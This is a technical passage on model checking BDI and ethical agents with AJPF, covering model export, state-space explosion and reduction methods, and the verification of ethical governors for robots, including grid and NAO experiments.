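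One objection to exporting is that the second tool no longer checks the program itself. Dennis and colleagues reply that AJPF's own search already works on the map, which AJPF builds automatically from the running program. This is fair, but exporting adds software that also has to be correct. On the other hand, Dennis and colleagues trust Spin's search more than their own, which they had tested but not optimised.

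Exports to Prism, like the one for the grid search in the previous section, needed an extra step because Java PathFinder doesn't record probabilities. The researchers added a Java class that records the probability of each option in a random choice. They then gave the three-plan aircraft a radar that detects a potential collision 90% of the time. AJPF produced a model of 16 states, and Prism calculated a 90% probability that the aircraft evades when a collision is possible. A larger version, with an air traffic control agent and 22 plans in total, also gave 90%. These results were obvious in advance, so they mainly test the export. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) uses the same method to calculate probabilities for a robot that tries to keep people out of a hole.

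The printed aircraft example has two slips. In AJPF's version of the model, the aircraft has evaded by state 6, but in the Prism version it has not evaded until state 7. This delay doesn't change the 90%, but it could change the answer to a question about timing. The researchers also checked a similar formula in AJPF alone:

B collision ⇒ ◇A evade

They say this means that if the aircraft comes to believe there will be a collision, it eventually evades. But like the lifter formula in the manual, the printed formula lacks a □, so it would pass without testing the evasion plan.

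### Other agent languages and other tools

GOAL is a BDI language in which rules choose actions directly from the agent's beliefs and goals. Dennis and colleagues wrote a GOAL interpreter with the Agent Infrastructure Layer in about two weeks, and AJPF can check GOAL programs that run on it. They also checked a system in which GOAL, Gwendolen and SAAPL agents worked together. However, GOAL already has a standard interpreter, and the one Dennis and colleagues wrote implements a variant of the language. They haven't proved that the variant is equivalent to the published definition, though they think a proof would be feasible. If an engineer checks a program on one interpreter and deploys it on the other, the result depends on both behaving the same way. Gwendolen avoids this problem because its interpreter was written for AJPF.

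Switching to another model checker for GOAL might not have saved much time. The 2011 paper cites a 2010 comparison that found tools built on existing model checkers were all similarly slow.

Brahms is an agent language for simulating how people and machines work together. Hunter and colleagues wrote a Brahms simulator in Java and used Java PathFinder to generate models for Spin. They tried this method on examples from air traffic control and healthcare. Their work, published in 2013, gave Dennis, Fisher and Webster the idea of exporting models from AJPF. But the method didn't deal directly with beliefs and intentions, so checking a property such as "the agent never knowingly chooses a worse plan" would need extra work.

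With a theorem prover, someone describes the agent in logic and proves that the description implies the requirement. Unlike a search by AJPF, a proof can cover infinitely many cases. But Dennis and colleagues point out that theorem proving is only partly automatic and usually needs experts. A theorem prover could also be used to prove that the interpreters' Java code follows the definition of the language, which would remove an assumption from every AJPF result. Dennis and colleagues call this a significant task and haven't attempted it.

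The methods differ in what they check and what else has to be right:

| Method | What the tool checks | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Gwendolen or Ethan in AJPF | The program on its own interpreter | Java PathFinder and AJPF's search |
| GOAL in AJPF | The program on the Liverpool interpreter | The same, plus a match with the standard interpreter |
| AJPF to Spin or Prism | A model generated by running the program | Java PathFinder, the export and the second model checker |
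| Brahms through Java PathFinder | A model generated from a simulator | The simulator, the export and the second model checker |
| AgentSpeak translated for Spin | A translation of the program | The translation and Spin |
| Theorem proving | A description of the program in logic | The description and the prover |

Every verification method also relies on its description of the agent's surroundings. In AJPF's case, according to the MCAPL Project, some Java methods have alternative versions that run only during model checking, to make it faster. An error in one version could affect the check without affecting the aircraft, or the other way round.

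The MCAPL Project's repository still accepts bug reports and contributions, and its 2024 release includes Gwendolen, Ethan and GOAL. That release runs only on Java 8, which dates from 2014, because its copy of Java PathFinder doesn't work with later versions. Anyone repeating the checks therefore needs Java 8, and AJPF couldn't run on the Java virtual machine of an aircraft that used a newer version.

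## State-space explosion and what reduces it

The 2013 check on the erratic intruder explored 54 states, and the satellite checks explored between 33 and 16,609. These are small numbers for a model checker, but the agents were also small and their surroundings restricted. Each extra percept, plan, principle or agent can multiply the number of states, an effect called state-space explosion. AJPF reaches its limit early because it takes a large fraction of a second to process each state. Dennis and colleagues called this slowness the most urgent problem left by their satellite work.

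### Where the states come from

*Logic Column 19* (2007), an article on model checking for logics of time and knowledge, gives the general rule that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the program. A percept acts like a yes-or-no variable. The counts in this subsection are calculated, not measured, and show how many cases a model checker might have to try.

**Percepts.** If n percepts vary independently, the environment can send 2ⁿ different inputs at each step. The cruise control agent from earlier has four percepts, which makes 16 inputs. The code for changing lanes uses seven others, which makes 128. An agent that did both jobs would have 11 percepts and 2,048 inputs.

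Percepts that carry values enlarge the state space even more. The satellite agent can receive 25 separate facts: 8 for being close to a position, 8 for having a plan to reach one, 3 for broken thrusters and 6 for fuel lines in use (two per thruster). If all of them could vary freely, there would be 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible inputs every time the satellite acted.

**Labels on plans.** An ethical agent also depends on the principles that the planner attaches to each plan. With p plans and k principles, there are 2^(pk) ways to attach them. Three plans and four principles give the 4,096 labellings mentioned earlier. Four plans and four principles give 65,536, and four plans and five principles give 1,048,576.

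With fixed labels, Ethan always tries its plans in the same order. Four plans then lead to only five endings, because either one of the plans works or all four fail. If the labels vary, any of the 4! = 24 orders can occur. Four plans and four principles allow 65,536 labellings, each with five endings, which makes 327,680 cases.

**Interleaved intentions.** By default, a Gwendolen agent works on its intentions in turn, so having several doesn't create branches by itself. But one intention can wait for a belief while another continues, so two intentions of five steps each can reach up to 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of positions, and three can reach up to 216. A new percept may arrive at any of these combinations.

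Several agents can take turns in any order. Two agents with five steps each can interleave them in 252 ways, and three agents in 756,756 ways. A model checker doesn't have to follow each order separately, because it doesn't explore a state again once it has visited it. If the three agents don't affect one another, they have only 216 combinations of positions, but each additional five-step agent multiplies that number by six.

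The formula adds states too, since AJPF searches the program and the formula's automaton together. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) includes a theorem that checking formulas in a related logic, about what groups of agents can bring about using their plans, takes at most exponential time in the number of agents and goals.

### Three options under three rules

One ethical check has few enough cases to count them all. Dennis and Fisher describe a governor agent that compares a robot's possible tasks using Asimov's three laws of robotics. During the check, the environment supplied the result for each law and each pair of tasks, which was that the first task was better, the second was better, or the two were equally good.

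The three tasks, A, B and C, form three pairs. Each pair is compared under three laws, which makes nine comparisons. Each comparison has three possible results, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 cases.

Many of these cases make no sense as rankings. Under a single law, there are 27 patterns of results, including one where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Sorting the patterns by how many pairs are equal shows which ones are consistent:

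| Equal pairs | Patterns | Consistent | What is wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | The preferences go round in a circle |
| One | 12 | 6 | Two equal tasks compare differently with the third |
| Two | 6 | 0 | Two tasks both equal the third but not each other |
| Three | 1 | 1 | |

Only 13 patterns of results for three tasks are consistent, so the three laws together give 13³ = 2,197 cases, about a ninth of the original number. The saving grows quickly with the number of tasks. Four tasks have six pairs, which give 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) cases, but they can be ranked consistently in only 75 ways, allowing ties, which reduces the number to 75³ = 421,875. Dennis and Fisher describe AJPF as trying all three results for each pair, so their check apparently kept the inconsistent patterns.

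An engineer can safely drop the inconsistent patterns if the simulator gives each task one number and compares the numbers exactly, because the patterns then can't occur. Some of them can occur if the simulator treats distances within 10 cm as equal. For example, if tasks A, B and C keep a person 100, 92 and 84 cm from danger, then A equals B and B equals C, but A is better than C. All six patterns in the third row of the table can arise this way. An engineer who keeps them has 19 patterns per law and 6,859 cases.

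Another option is symmetry reduction, which treats the tasks as interchangeable because renaming them shouldn't change which is best. This cuts the 2,197 cases to 380. But an agent that breaks ties by taking the first plan in its list doesn't treat its options alike, so the reduced search could miss a fault that occurs only when the worst task comes first.

The first shortcut doesn't work for Ethan. Ethan's plan order depends only on how the plans rank, and the 65,536 labellings of four plans produce only 75 rankings. But Ethan computes its comparisons from the labels, whereas the governor received them as input. Replacing the labels with rankings would skip the counting code, which is a large part of what an engineer wants to check.

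### How the published checks grew

The satellite paper lists which facts could vary in each check, so the number of inputs at each step is easy to work out. Here it is beside the states and times given earlier, which come from a 2.8 GHz MacBook:

| Agent | Facts that vary | Inputs per step (arithmetic) | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite without faults | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| Follower taking orders | 4 | 16 | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
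| Leader, one formation | 4 | 16 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Satellite, one thruster may break | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Leader, change of formation | 4 | 16 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |
| Satellite, any thruster may break | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The table's rows test different formulas and sometimes different programs, so they don't form a single growth curve. Checks with four varying facts had between 472 and 3,333 states. The larger of the two checks with thruster faults had 16 times as many inputs as the smaller one and about six times as many states, and it took nearly eleven times as long. But the smaller check had a longer formula, which probably increased its number of states.

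Search time isn't proportional to the number of states. Checking the leader's change of formation took almost as long as a search with five times as many states. Dennis and colleagues explain that generating a new state takes longer when the agent reasons heavily over its belief rules. This affects Ethan, whose rule others_violate searches through every untried plan and the principles each one violates. More plans and principles would therefore increase both the number of states and the time spent on each.

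The MacBook ran a 2012 version of its operating system, so the timings may be older than the 2018 paper. A modern laptop would be faster, but not by enough to handle many more percepts. If each percept doubled the number of states, a machine four times as fast could handle only two more percepts in the same time.

None of these rows shows growth with the number of agents, because each check covered a single agent. *TraceFix* (2026) gives an example of such growth from another field. It used TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+, to check protocols that coordinate groups of software agents. A protocol with three agents had 30 states, while one with seven agents, 17 message channels and six locks had 7.7 million.

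### Leaving out inputs that can't happen

The most direct way to reduce the state space is to stop the environment from sending impossible inputs. Dennis and her collaborators did this for cruise control by ruling out dangerous or contradictory use of the pedals. By a hand count, this leaves 10 of the 16 inputs. The restriction cut the number of states by about two-thirds and the checking time by about three-quarters, because it applies at every step. However, as described earlier, it also caused the check to miss a fault.

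Realistic restrictions greatly reduce the satellite's 33.5 million inputs, but not enough. If the satellite can be close to only one position at a time and each thruster uses exactly one fuel line, 147,456 inputs remain. Dennis and colleagues went much further and, for most checks, included only the middle position in the environment. Leaving out the other positions loses nothing only if every plan in the program treats all positions the same way.

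An assumption is easier to see when it is written into the formula instead of the environment, but this does not reduce the number of inputs and makes the automaton bigger. This is why the formula with assumptions for all three thrusters became too large to process.

### Taking coarser steps

Letting the world change less often also reduces the number of states. In the satellite checks, percepts change only when the agent acts. Suppose an agent with four true-or-false percepts goes through five reasoning cycles between actions. If the percepts could change in every cycle, there would be 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible input sequences before the next action, compared with 16 if they could change only once. The satellite paper does not measure the actual saving, which would be smaller because many sequences lead to the same state.

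The drawback is that nothing else can happen in the model while the agent is reasoning. This leaves out the case where the intruder turns away while an ethical agent is comparing its remaining plans. The agent might then start an emergency landing to avoid a danger that has already passed.

Space can be made coarser in the same way. Dennis and colleagues needed a finite number of states to check the robot that keeps people away from a hole, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of 25 squares. They accept that the grid does not reproduce the original experiment exactly. The robot and two people can occupy at most 25³ = 15,625 combinations of squares.

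### Slicing the program

Many plans in an agent have nothing to do with the formula being checked. Property-based slicing removes them before the search starts. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues introduced a version for AgentSpeak in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, and returned to the subject in *Property-based slicing for agent verification* (2009). Their algorithm has three stages:

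1. Draw a graph of the program, with arrows showing which goals, beliefs and actions can influence others, both directly and through the environment.
2. Take each belief, goal or action in the formula and mark every plan from which the arrows lead to it.
3. Delete the unmarked plans. If an agent has no plans left, delete the agent.

One formula for the cruise control program is □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe), meaning that the car accelerates only when it believes this is safe. The belief "safe" comes from outside the program, so only plans that can lead to accelerating matter. *Slicing Agent Programs for More Efficient Verification* (Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, 2018) prints a version of the program with nine plans. Following only the arrows inside the program leaves three of them. One accelerates towards the speed limit, one takes up that goal again when the speed drops, and one responds to the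 driver's pedal. The plans for waiting, braking and holding speed can be removed. A formula about braking would need a different slice.

According to Winikoff and colleagues, the 2009 work cut the running time for one property by 61%, a factor of about two and a half. This is a useful saving, but two extra percepts would cancel it if each one doubled the search.

Winikoff and colleagues point out that the older algorithm ignores the order of steps and plans, the agent's initial goals and the logical structure of the formula. Suppose one plan checks that the agent believes p and then performs an important action, while another plan deletes the belief p. The older algorithm keeps the second plan because it could block the first, even if it would never run early enough to matter. Their new method takes order and initial goals into account. It removes whatever the agent can't reach from its initial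 goals, then shortens the remaining plans by compressing steps that don't affect the formula. They call the gain "substantial".

After slicing, AJPF checks a different program from the one that will fly, so a mistake in the slicer could remove the fault the engineer is looking for. Winikoff and colleagues' method also rewrites some features of Gwendolen, such as guards that test for a goal, before it slices the program. Bordini and colleagues outlined a correctness proof for their algorithm, but Winikoff and colleagues left the proof for theirs to future work.

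Slicing would invalidate the verification of Ethan if an engineer applied it without changes. The 2013 formulas refer to beliefs such as concern(aircraft), which Ethan adds from inside its reasoning cycle. No plan adds them, so the graph would contain no arrows leading to them. The older algorithm would mark nothing and delete every plan, then the whole agent. The formulas would then hold only because no aircraft remained to violate them.

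An ethical formula compares the chosen plan with the rejected ones, so deleting a rejected plan can hide a bad choice. To prevent this, the slicer would have to treat every plan that competes for the same goal as relevant. It could still remove plans for unrelated goals and plans that the agent can never reach.

### Skipping orders that make no difference

If one agent updates its fuel belief while another sends a message about something else, it usually doesn't matter which happens first. Partial-order reduction uses this to avoid searching both orders. For three agents with five independent steps each, a full search that recognises repeated states would visit 216 states. In the ideal case, partial-order reduction follows one route through them and visits 16.

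*State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs* (Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2012) combines partial-order reduction with slicing and implements both for GOAL. It reports savings similar to those known from ordinary model checking. Combining the two methods makes sense because slicing shrinks the program, while partial-order reduction shrinks the search through what remains.

Partial-order reduction depends on knowing which steps are independent. Two steps are dependent if one can change a belief that the other reads, or if the formula could be true in one order and false in the other. If the tool wrongly treats such steps as independent, it may skip the only order that violates the formula. For a single ethical agent, the method probably saves little, because the agent's intentions already take turns in a fixed order and most of the branching comes from percepts and labels.

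It is unclear how widely these reductions are used. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reports that an interpreter-based checker for agent programs uses no state-space reduction and is therefore much less efficient than advanced model checkers. It also describes earlier work by other researchers that translates single-agent GOAL programs into input for the probabilistic model checkers Storm or Prism. This gains the speed of a mature tool, but the tool checks a translation instead of the original program.

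### Searching once and using faster tools

Exporting a model from AJPF to Spin leaves the number of states unchanged but avoids rerunning the agent for each formula. This matters for ethical policies because the number of formulas can explode too. The intruder check took 21 to 25 seconds per formula, so checking the 1,023 formulas for ten separately ranked principles would take six to seven hours, even if the agent stayed the same size. Spin needed 4 to 24 seconds for each satellite formula and should need less on a model as small as the intruder's.

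In *TraceFix*, the model checker TLC checked every protocol in under a minute, including the one with 7.7 million states, and half of them in under a second. It was this fast because it didn't have to run an agent. AJPF would need about 25 days to check 7.7 million states at the speed of its largest satellite check. But TLC checked a description of how the agents coordinate, which had to be written first. Exporting a model from AJPF avoids that step, but AJPF still has to visit every state at its own speed.

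Other methods need a compact description of the system from the start. Symbolic model checkers use formulas to represent whole sets of states instead of listing the states one by one. Bounded model checkers look for errors within a fixed number of steps, which can find faults quickly but, without further argument, can't rule them out in longer executions. AJPF can't use these methods directly because it finds each next state by running the program.

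Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, also start from the agents' descriptions. Their tool removes user-chosen variables from each one and never builds the combined model, so it avoids the explosion that other reductions face when they must generate a huge model before shrinking it. The user has to know which variables matter, and for an ethical agent it would be risky to remove any that the labels depend on.

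### Checking one agent at a time

Checking several agents together multiplies their state counts, while checking them separately only adds them. The check of one follower satellite took 472 states. If four followers could each be in any of 472 states independently, they would have 472⁴, or about 50 billion, combinations. Dennis and colleagues instead checked the leader and one follower separately, with the environment simulating the other agents' messages.

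The separate results must be combined in a proof. For the rescue robots, AJPF verified that the searcher sends a message if it finds a human, and that the lifter frees the human if it receives such a message. Assuming that messages arrive, a theorem prover then derived that if the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free. Dennis and colleagues say this approach reduces both the search and the size of the automaton because each formula is shorter, but they don't give timings for the comparison.

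The proof must not be circular. For example, two aircraft at a crossing might each be programmed to wait until the other has gone. Each satisfies the formula "if the other eventually goes, I eventually go". Someone who used each aircraft's result as the other's assumption could conclude that both eventually go, but both wait forever. The rescue robots avoid this problem because the searcher does its part without waiting for the lifter.

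Checking agents separately also works less well when the ethical question is about the group. If two aircraft each choose their least bad plan, the two plans together may cause a collision, even though neither plan was labelled with that outcome. Separate checks can't reveal this, because each aircraft's choice is correct given the labels.

### The largest ethical agent checked so far

The published state count for Ethan is still the 54 states of the intruder check, which had one agent, three plans from the planner and four principles. In 2013 Dennis and colleagues wrote that the question of how the approach scales "remains open". Later robot work used different agents but not many more options. Dennis and Fisher's governor compared two or three tasks, and the formulas for the consequence engine compared four actions. If each of those four actions could have any combination of four outcomes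 (a person or the robot falling into the hole or colliding), there would be 65,536 labellings, probably the largest set of cases in this group.

Program model checking of other BDI agents has covered more states, with 16,609 for a satellite and 23,655 for two rubbish-burning robots. These checks show that AJPF can handle tens of thousands of states in runs that take hours. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the check runs offline, so a slow search delays the engineers but not the agent. At 0.3 seconds per state, an overnight run would cover about 100,000 states. That is more than the 65,536 labellings of four plans and four principles, but fewer than the 327,680 cases that arise when each plan can also succeed or fail. A fifth plan would multiply the number of labellings by 16.

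Recent work has not clearly moved this limit. *TraceFix* reached millions of states in 2026, but its protocols contain no beliefs, intentions or ranked principles. The tool in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) avoids the explosion by checking only the runs it is given. It tests each step of a finite sequence of states and actions against a set of rules, so it always finishes. This could be useful for examining the log of a real flight, but it can't show that an agent would have chosen well on other runs.

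## Verifying an ethical governor on a robot

In Ethan, the agent that controls the aircraft also makes the ethical choice. An ethical governor is a separate component, so engineers can add one to a robot whose ordinary controller has no ethical reasoning, and check it without checking the rest of the robot. Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool have tried this on one problem, in which a robot travelling to a destination detects a person heading for danger and may have to leave its task to block the person's path.

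In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher credit Ronald Arkin's group, which built the weapons governor described earlier, with the first governor. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. If a lethal action breaks no prohibition, Arkin's governor also searches for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position that should destroy the target with the least collateral damage. The group assumed the system could identify its targets accurately, and supplied that information in its test scenarios. Shim and Arkin later used the same design in healthcare. Their governor monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, and steps in with a remark or gesture if, for example, someone raises their voice.

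A governor that only vetoes harmful actions can still let a person walk into a hole. To prevent this, it has to predict what will happen to the person under each of the robot's options, including standing still.

### Simulating each action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call their governor a consequence engine. It contains a simulation of the robot and everything around it. Every half second, the engine simulates about 30 possible next actions, looking 10 seconds ahead, and predicts what each would do to the robot and to anyone nearby. It then scores the danger. In their illustration, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole:

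| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it allows only the actions with the lowest score for the person. Here it allows only "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the person before they reach the hole.

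In this design, the controller offers every possible action, so inhibiting all but one amounts to choosing it. That leaves only a small difference between controlling the robot and inhibiting bad actions, though a post on Robohub stresses that the engine only inhibits.

Winfield and colleagues tested a consequence engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. They put it in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other e-pucks, standing in for people, avoided obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, so the first robot could divert one by driving up to it. A laptop ran the simulation and a tracking system supplied each robot's position, so the trials didn't test whether the robot could detect the danger with its own sensors.

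On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one stand-in heading for the hole, it diverted the stand-in in every run. The researchers then sent two towards the hole at once from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% (roughly 19 runs), including both in 9% (roughly 3 runs), and saved neither in about 14 runs. In one of those 14, the engine favoured neither stand-in, and the robot tried to reach both and failed.

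The successes came from noise, because the stand-ins never started at exactly the same place or time and the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. They also thought roboticists and ethicists would have to design ethical robots together.

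The robot in these trials used potential functions instead of the table of scores. These are formulas that give every point in an area a value. One pulled the robot towards its goal, and a stronger one pulled it towards anyone in danger. The engine added the values at 30 points on a grid. This works well for steering but is poorly suited to model checking, because sums of arbitrary numbers can't be reduced to a short list of cases to check.

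### A version that AJPF could check

The original engine was a Python program that mixed the ethical reasoning with the rest of the action selection. AJPF needs Java, so in 2015 Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, wrote a new engine using the Agent Infrastructure Layer. They returned to scoring outcomes, and the prototype took less than a week to write. The engine works in two steps.

The ethical governor first simulates each available action and labels it with outcomes, such as "a human falls in the hole" or "the robot collides". It then adds up the scores of each action's outcomes for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for the robot. Finally, the robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

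The four actions in the table have totals of 10, 10, 4 and 10 for the person, so only "ahead right" passes the first filter. If nobody were near the hole, all four would pass, and the second filter would remove only the action that drops the robot into the hole.

The filter also differs from the 2014 rule when two actions are equally good for the person and better than the rest, but one of them wrecks the robot. The 2014 rule allows both, while the filter removes the one that wrecks the robot.

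The order of actors is strict, so no harm to the robot can outweigh any harm to a person. Dennis and colleagues think this is too simple, since it might be acceptable for a robot to pass too close to somebody to prevent its own destruction. Harms to the same type of actor do add up, unlike violations in Ethan's plan order. A collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, so two collisions are better than one fall, but three are worse.

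### What held on the grid and what didn't

Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that has a hole in the centre. The robot and two people start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the people never fall into the hole, because they sometimes do when the hole lies between them and the robot. In that case the robot can't reach the person in a straight line without falling in first.

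The researchers then checked a narrower property: if a person is in danger and the robot has a safe path to them, that person never falls in. To express it, they added two percepts, one for danger and one for a safe path, that did not affect the robot's behaviour. AJPF proved the property for both people.

This result is surprising because the robot can't rescue two people at once. If both were in danger and the robot had a safe path to each, it would have to abandon one, and the property would fail. The robot's first move prevented this situation. The robot can't tell that someone is in danger until that person has taken a step, so it always goes first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. Whenever both people then approached the hole together, the hole was between the robot and the second person, so the robot had no safe path to that person.

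The property therefore exempts the robot only from rescues it could not make. For the second person, it may hold vacuously, since the paper doesn't report whether that person was ever in danger while a safe path was open. The test described earlier, checking a formula which states that this condition never occurs, would show whether it does.

AJPF also exported the model to Prism, a probabilistic model checker, which calculated that the first person never falls in and the second falls in with probability 0.71875. So on the grid, at least one person always stays out of the hole, and both do in about 28% of runs. With the e-pucks, at least one stayed out in 58% of runs and both did in 9%.

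Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the cruder environment. The robot can cross the grid in a single step, and the people on it stop and start at random, whereas the e-pucks moved steadily. They note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good first moves. So 0.71875 isn't an estimate of how often a real robot would fail. It is still more informative than a failed attempt to prove that nobody ever falls in, because it shows that the robot's habit of starting in the corner puts all the risk on one person.

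### Checking the engine alone

Results on the grid depend on the layout of the squares as well as on how well the engine chooses, so Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and the environment labelled each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, a human collides, the robot falls, or the robot collides. AJPF checked every labelling.

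AJPF's property language can examine an agent's mental states, such as its beliefs and goals, but the engine had none. As with Ethan, the researchers therefore made it record what the formulas needed, here the predicted outcomes and the selected actions, as beliefs. In readable names, the main formula is:

```
□((B selected(a1) ∧ B outcome(a1, human_falls)) ⇒
     (B outcome(a2, human_falls) ∧ B outcome(a3, human_falls) ∧ B outcome(a4, human_falls)))
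```

This means that if the engine selects an action that lets a human fall, every other action would also let a human fall. A similar formula covers the robot. If the engine selects an action that drops the robot into the hole, every other action would also drop the robot in, or would let a human fall or collide. AJPF proved these formulas and similar ones for the other outcomes.

They have the same gap as the 2013 formulas for Ethan. Suppose a₁ makes the robot bump into a person and then fall in the hole, while a₂ only makes it bump into the person. The filter should reject a₁. But a faulty engine that ignored the robot's safety whenever a person would be hurt anyway would also select a₁, and every formula would still hold, because a₂ harms a human as well. An extra formula could catch this by requiring that, if the selected action causes both a human collision and a robot fall, every other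 action causes a human or a robot to fall.

The labels also contain each outcome at most once, so the check never covered a choice between one person falling and two. The engine's designers had added up the scores partly to minimise the number of people harmed.

Another limit of the engine's design is that it evaluates one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move will leave it with only bad options afterwards. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) raises this problem about governors and consequence engines in general, and proposes scoring a machine's whole course of behaviour instead.

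### A governor that can ask for more options

The 2014 engine could evaluate every action only because the arena was small enough to divide into a few dozen points. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built a second version, for small humanoid NAO robots, that simulated only a limited set of options. Dennis and Fisher point out that the robot's ordinary controller had to generate those options, so some of the ethical reasoning was hidden inside the controller.

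In 2019 the Bristol and Liverpool researchers gave the governor a planner of its own. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe a layer that sits between the part of the robot that picks tasks and the part that turns them into movements. It works like this:

1. The controller suggests tasks, which in the experiments meant walking to one of two objects.
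2. A simulation predicts how close each task would bring the person and the robot to danger, and how close it would bring the robot to its objective.
3. If every suggested task leaves the person too close to danger, the planner proposes three points on the person's predicted path. One is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along.
4. A BDI reasoner compares all the tasks and picks one.

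A fourth module logs the beliefs, comparisons and choices so that people can examine them later.

This governor calls its planner when all the options are bad for the person, whereas Ethan does so only when it has run out of plans. But the planner relies on a rule of thumb written for this scenario, and Bremner and colleagues say its suggestions are unlikely to be the best possible.

The reasoner uses the three laws of robotics from Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, but don't recommend them as a real code of ethics. They added two tie-breakers. If the person is far from danger, the robot prefers a task that lets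 it wait longer at the interception point. If the person is close to danger, it prefers a shorter walk, because it might fall while walking.

Each law has a measurement and a threshold. For the first law, the measurement is the person's distance from danger, and the threshold in most of the trials was 1.5 metres. Two tasks that both keep the person beyond 1.5 metres are equally good under this law. If only one does, the reasoner prefers it, and if neither does, it prefers the one that keeps the person farther from danger. The reasoner compares tasks under the first law, then uses the second and third to settle ties. Unlike Ethan, it considers how bad a violation is. Choosing the thresholds is an ethical decision, and Bremner and colleagues note that raising the threshold for the robot's own danger could make the robot more inclined to protect itself.

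The team wrote the reasoner with BDIPython, a Python library they had developed, because robotics programmers already know Python and few know a BDI language. They also thought that joining programs written in two languages would make mistakes more likely.

### Five trials with two robots

The experiments used one NAO as the ethical robot and another in place of the person, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

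| Trial | Stand-in for the person | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, by command | Went to A |
| Save the human | Walks to A | B | Intercepted, then went to B |
| Save the human and obey | Walks to A | A, by command | Intercepted, then went to A |
| Save the human, with tie-breakers | Walks to A | B | Intercepted closer to A, then went to B |

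Each row shows one trial, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several. The conditions favoured the robot, which walked about twice as fast as the stand-in and got everyone's position from a tracking system. But in the third trial the simulation's walking times were wrong, and the robot arrived from the side. It still succeeded because it replanned about once a second. In the last trial, the robot chose a later point on the path because of its preference for a longer wait, and it intercepted the stand-in from directly in front.

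The trials show the laws overriding one another in the right order in a few situations. The model checker then tried every possible result of the comparisons.

### Two tasks, then three

During model checking, the environment supplied the result of each comparison (better, worse or equal) directly, so AJPF didn't need the arena, the simulator or any distances. The formulas use the operator P for these results because AJPF treats them as percepts.

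Two of the printed formulas don't match the explanations beside them. The first, taken literally, forbids the robot from choosing the task that is better for the person. These versions follow the explanations, with readable names:

```
□(B current(t1) ⇒ ¬P safer_for_human(t2, t1))
□((B current(t1) ∧ P obeys_better(t2, t1))    ⇒ P safer_for_human(t1, t2))
□((B current(t1) ∧ P safer_for_robot(t2, t1)) ⇒ (P safer_for_human(t1, t2) ∨ P obeys_better(t1, t2)))
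```

The first formula specifies that the robot never chooses a task if the other task is better for the person. The second specifies that it chooses the less obedient task only if that task is safer for the person. The third specifies that it puts itself in more danger only to protect the person or obey the command.

Together these formulas cover the ties that the formulas for Ethan and the consequence engine missed. If the robot wrongly picked t₁ over t₂, the first law on which the two differ would favour t₂, and the formula for that law would fail. The formulas don't cover the two tie-breakers.

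Bremner and colleagues ran the checks on a 3.4 GHz iMac with 8 GB of memory:

| Tasks | Comparison results allowed | States | Time per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | All | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | All | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Only consistent ones | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The researchers also tried to prove that the reasoner always eventually chooses a task. With three tasks and no restrictions, the attempt failed quickly because the environment can produce the circular preferences described earlier. No task is then the best, so the reasoner chooses nothing.

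They removed these cases by assuming that the comparisons are never circular. AJPF then proved, in about three days, the three formulas and that the reasoner always chooses a task. Dennis and Fisher's shorter 2024 account leaves out this restriction and reads as though AJPF had tried every combination for three tasks.

The assumption is reasonable for this robot. Its thresholds have the same effect as capping every distance at the threshold and then comparing the results exactly, so the comparisons can't form a circle. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs of the assumption in their supplementary material.

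The largest check explores about a hundred times as many states as the largest satellite check. AJPF can therefore handle more than tens of thousands of states if the engineers are willing to wait three days per formula.

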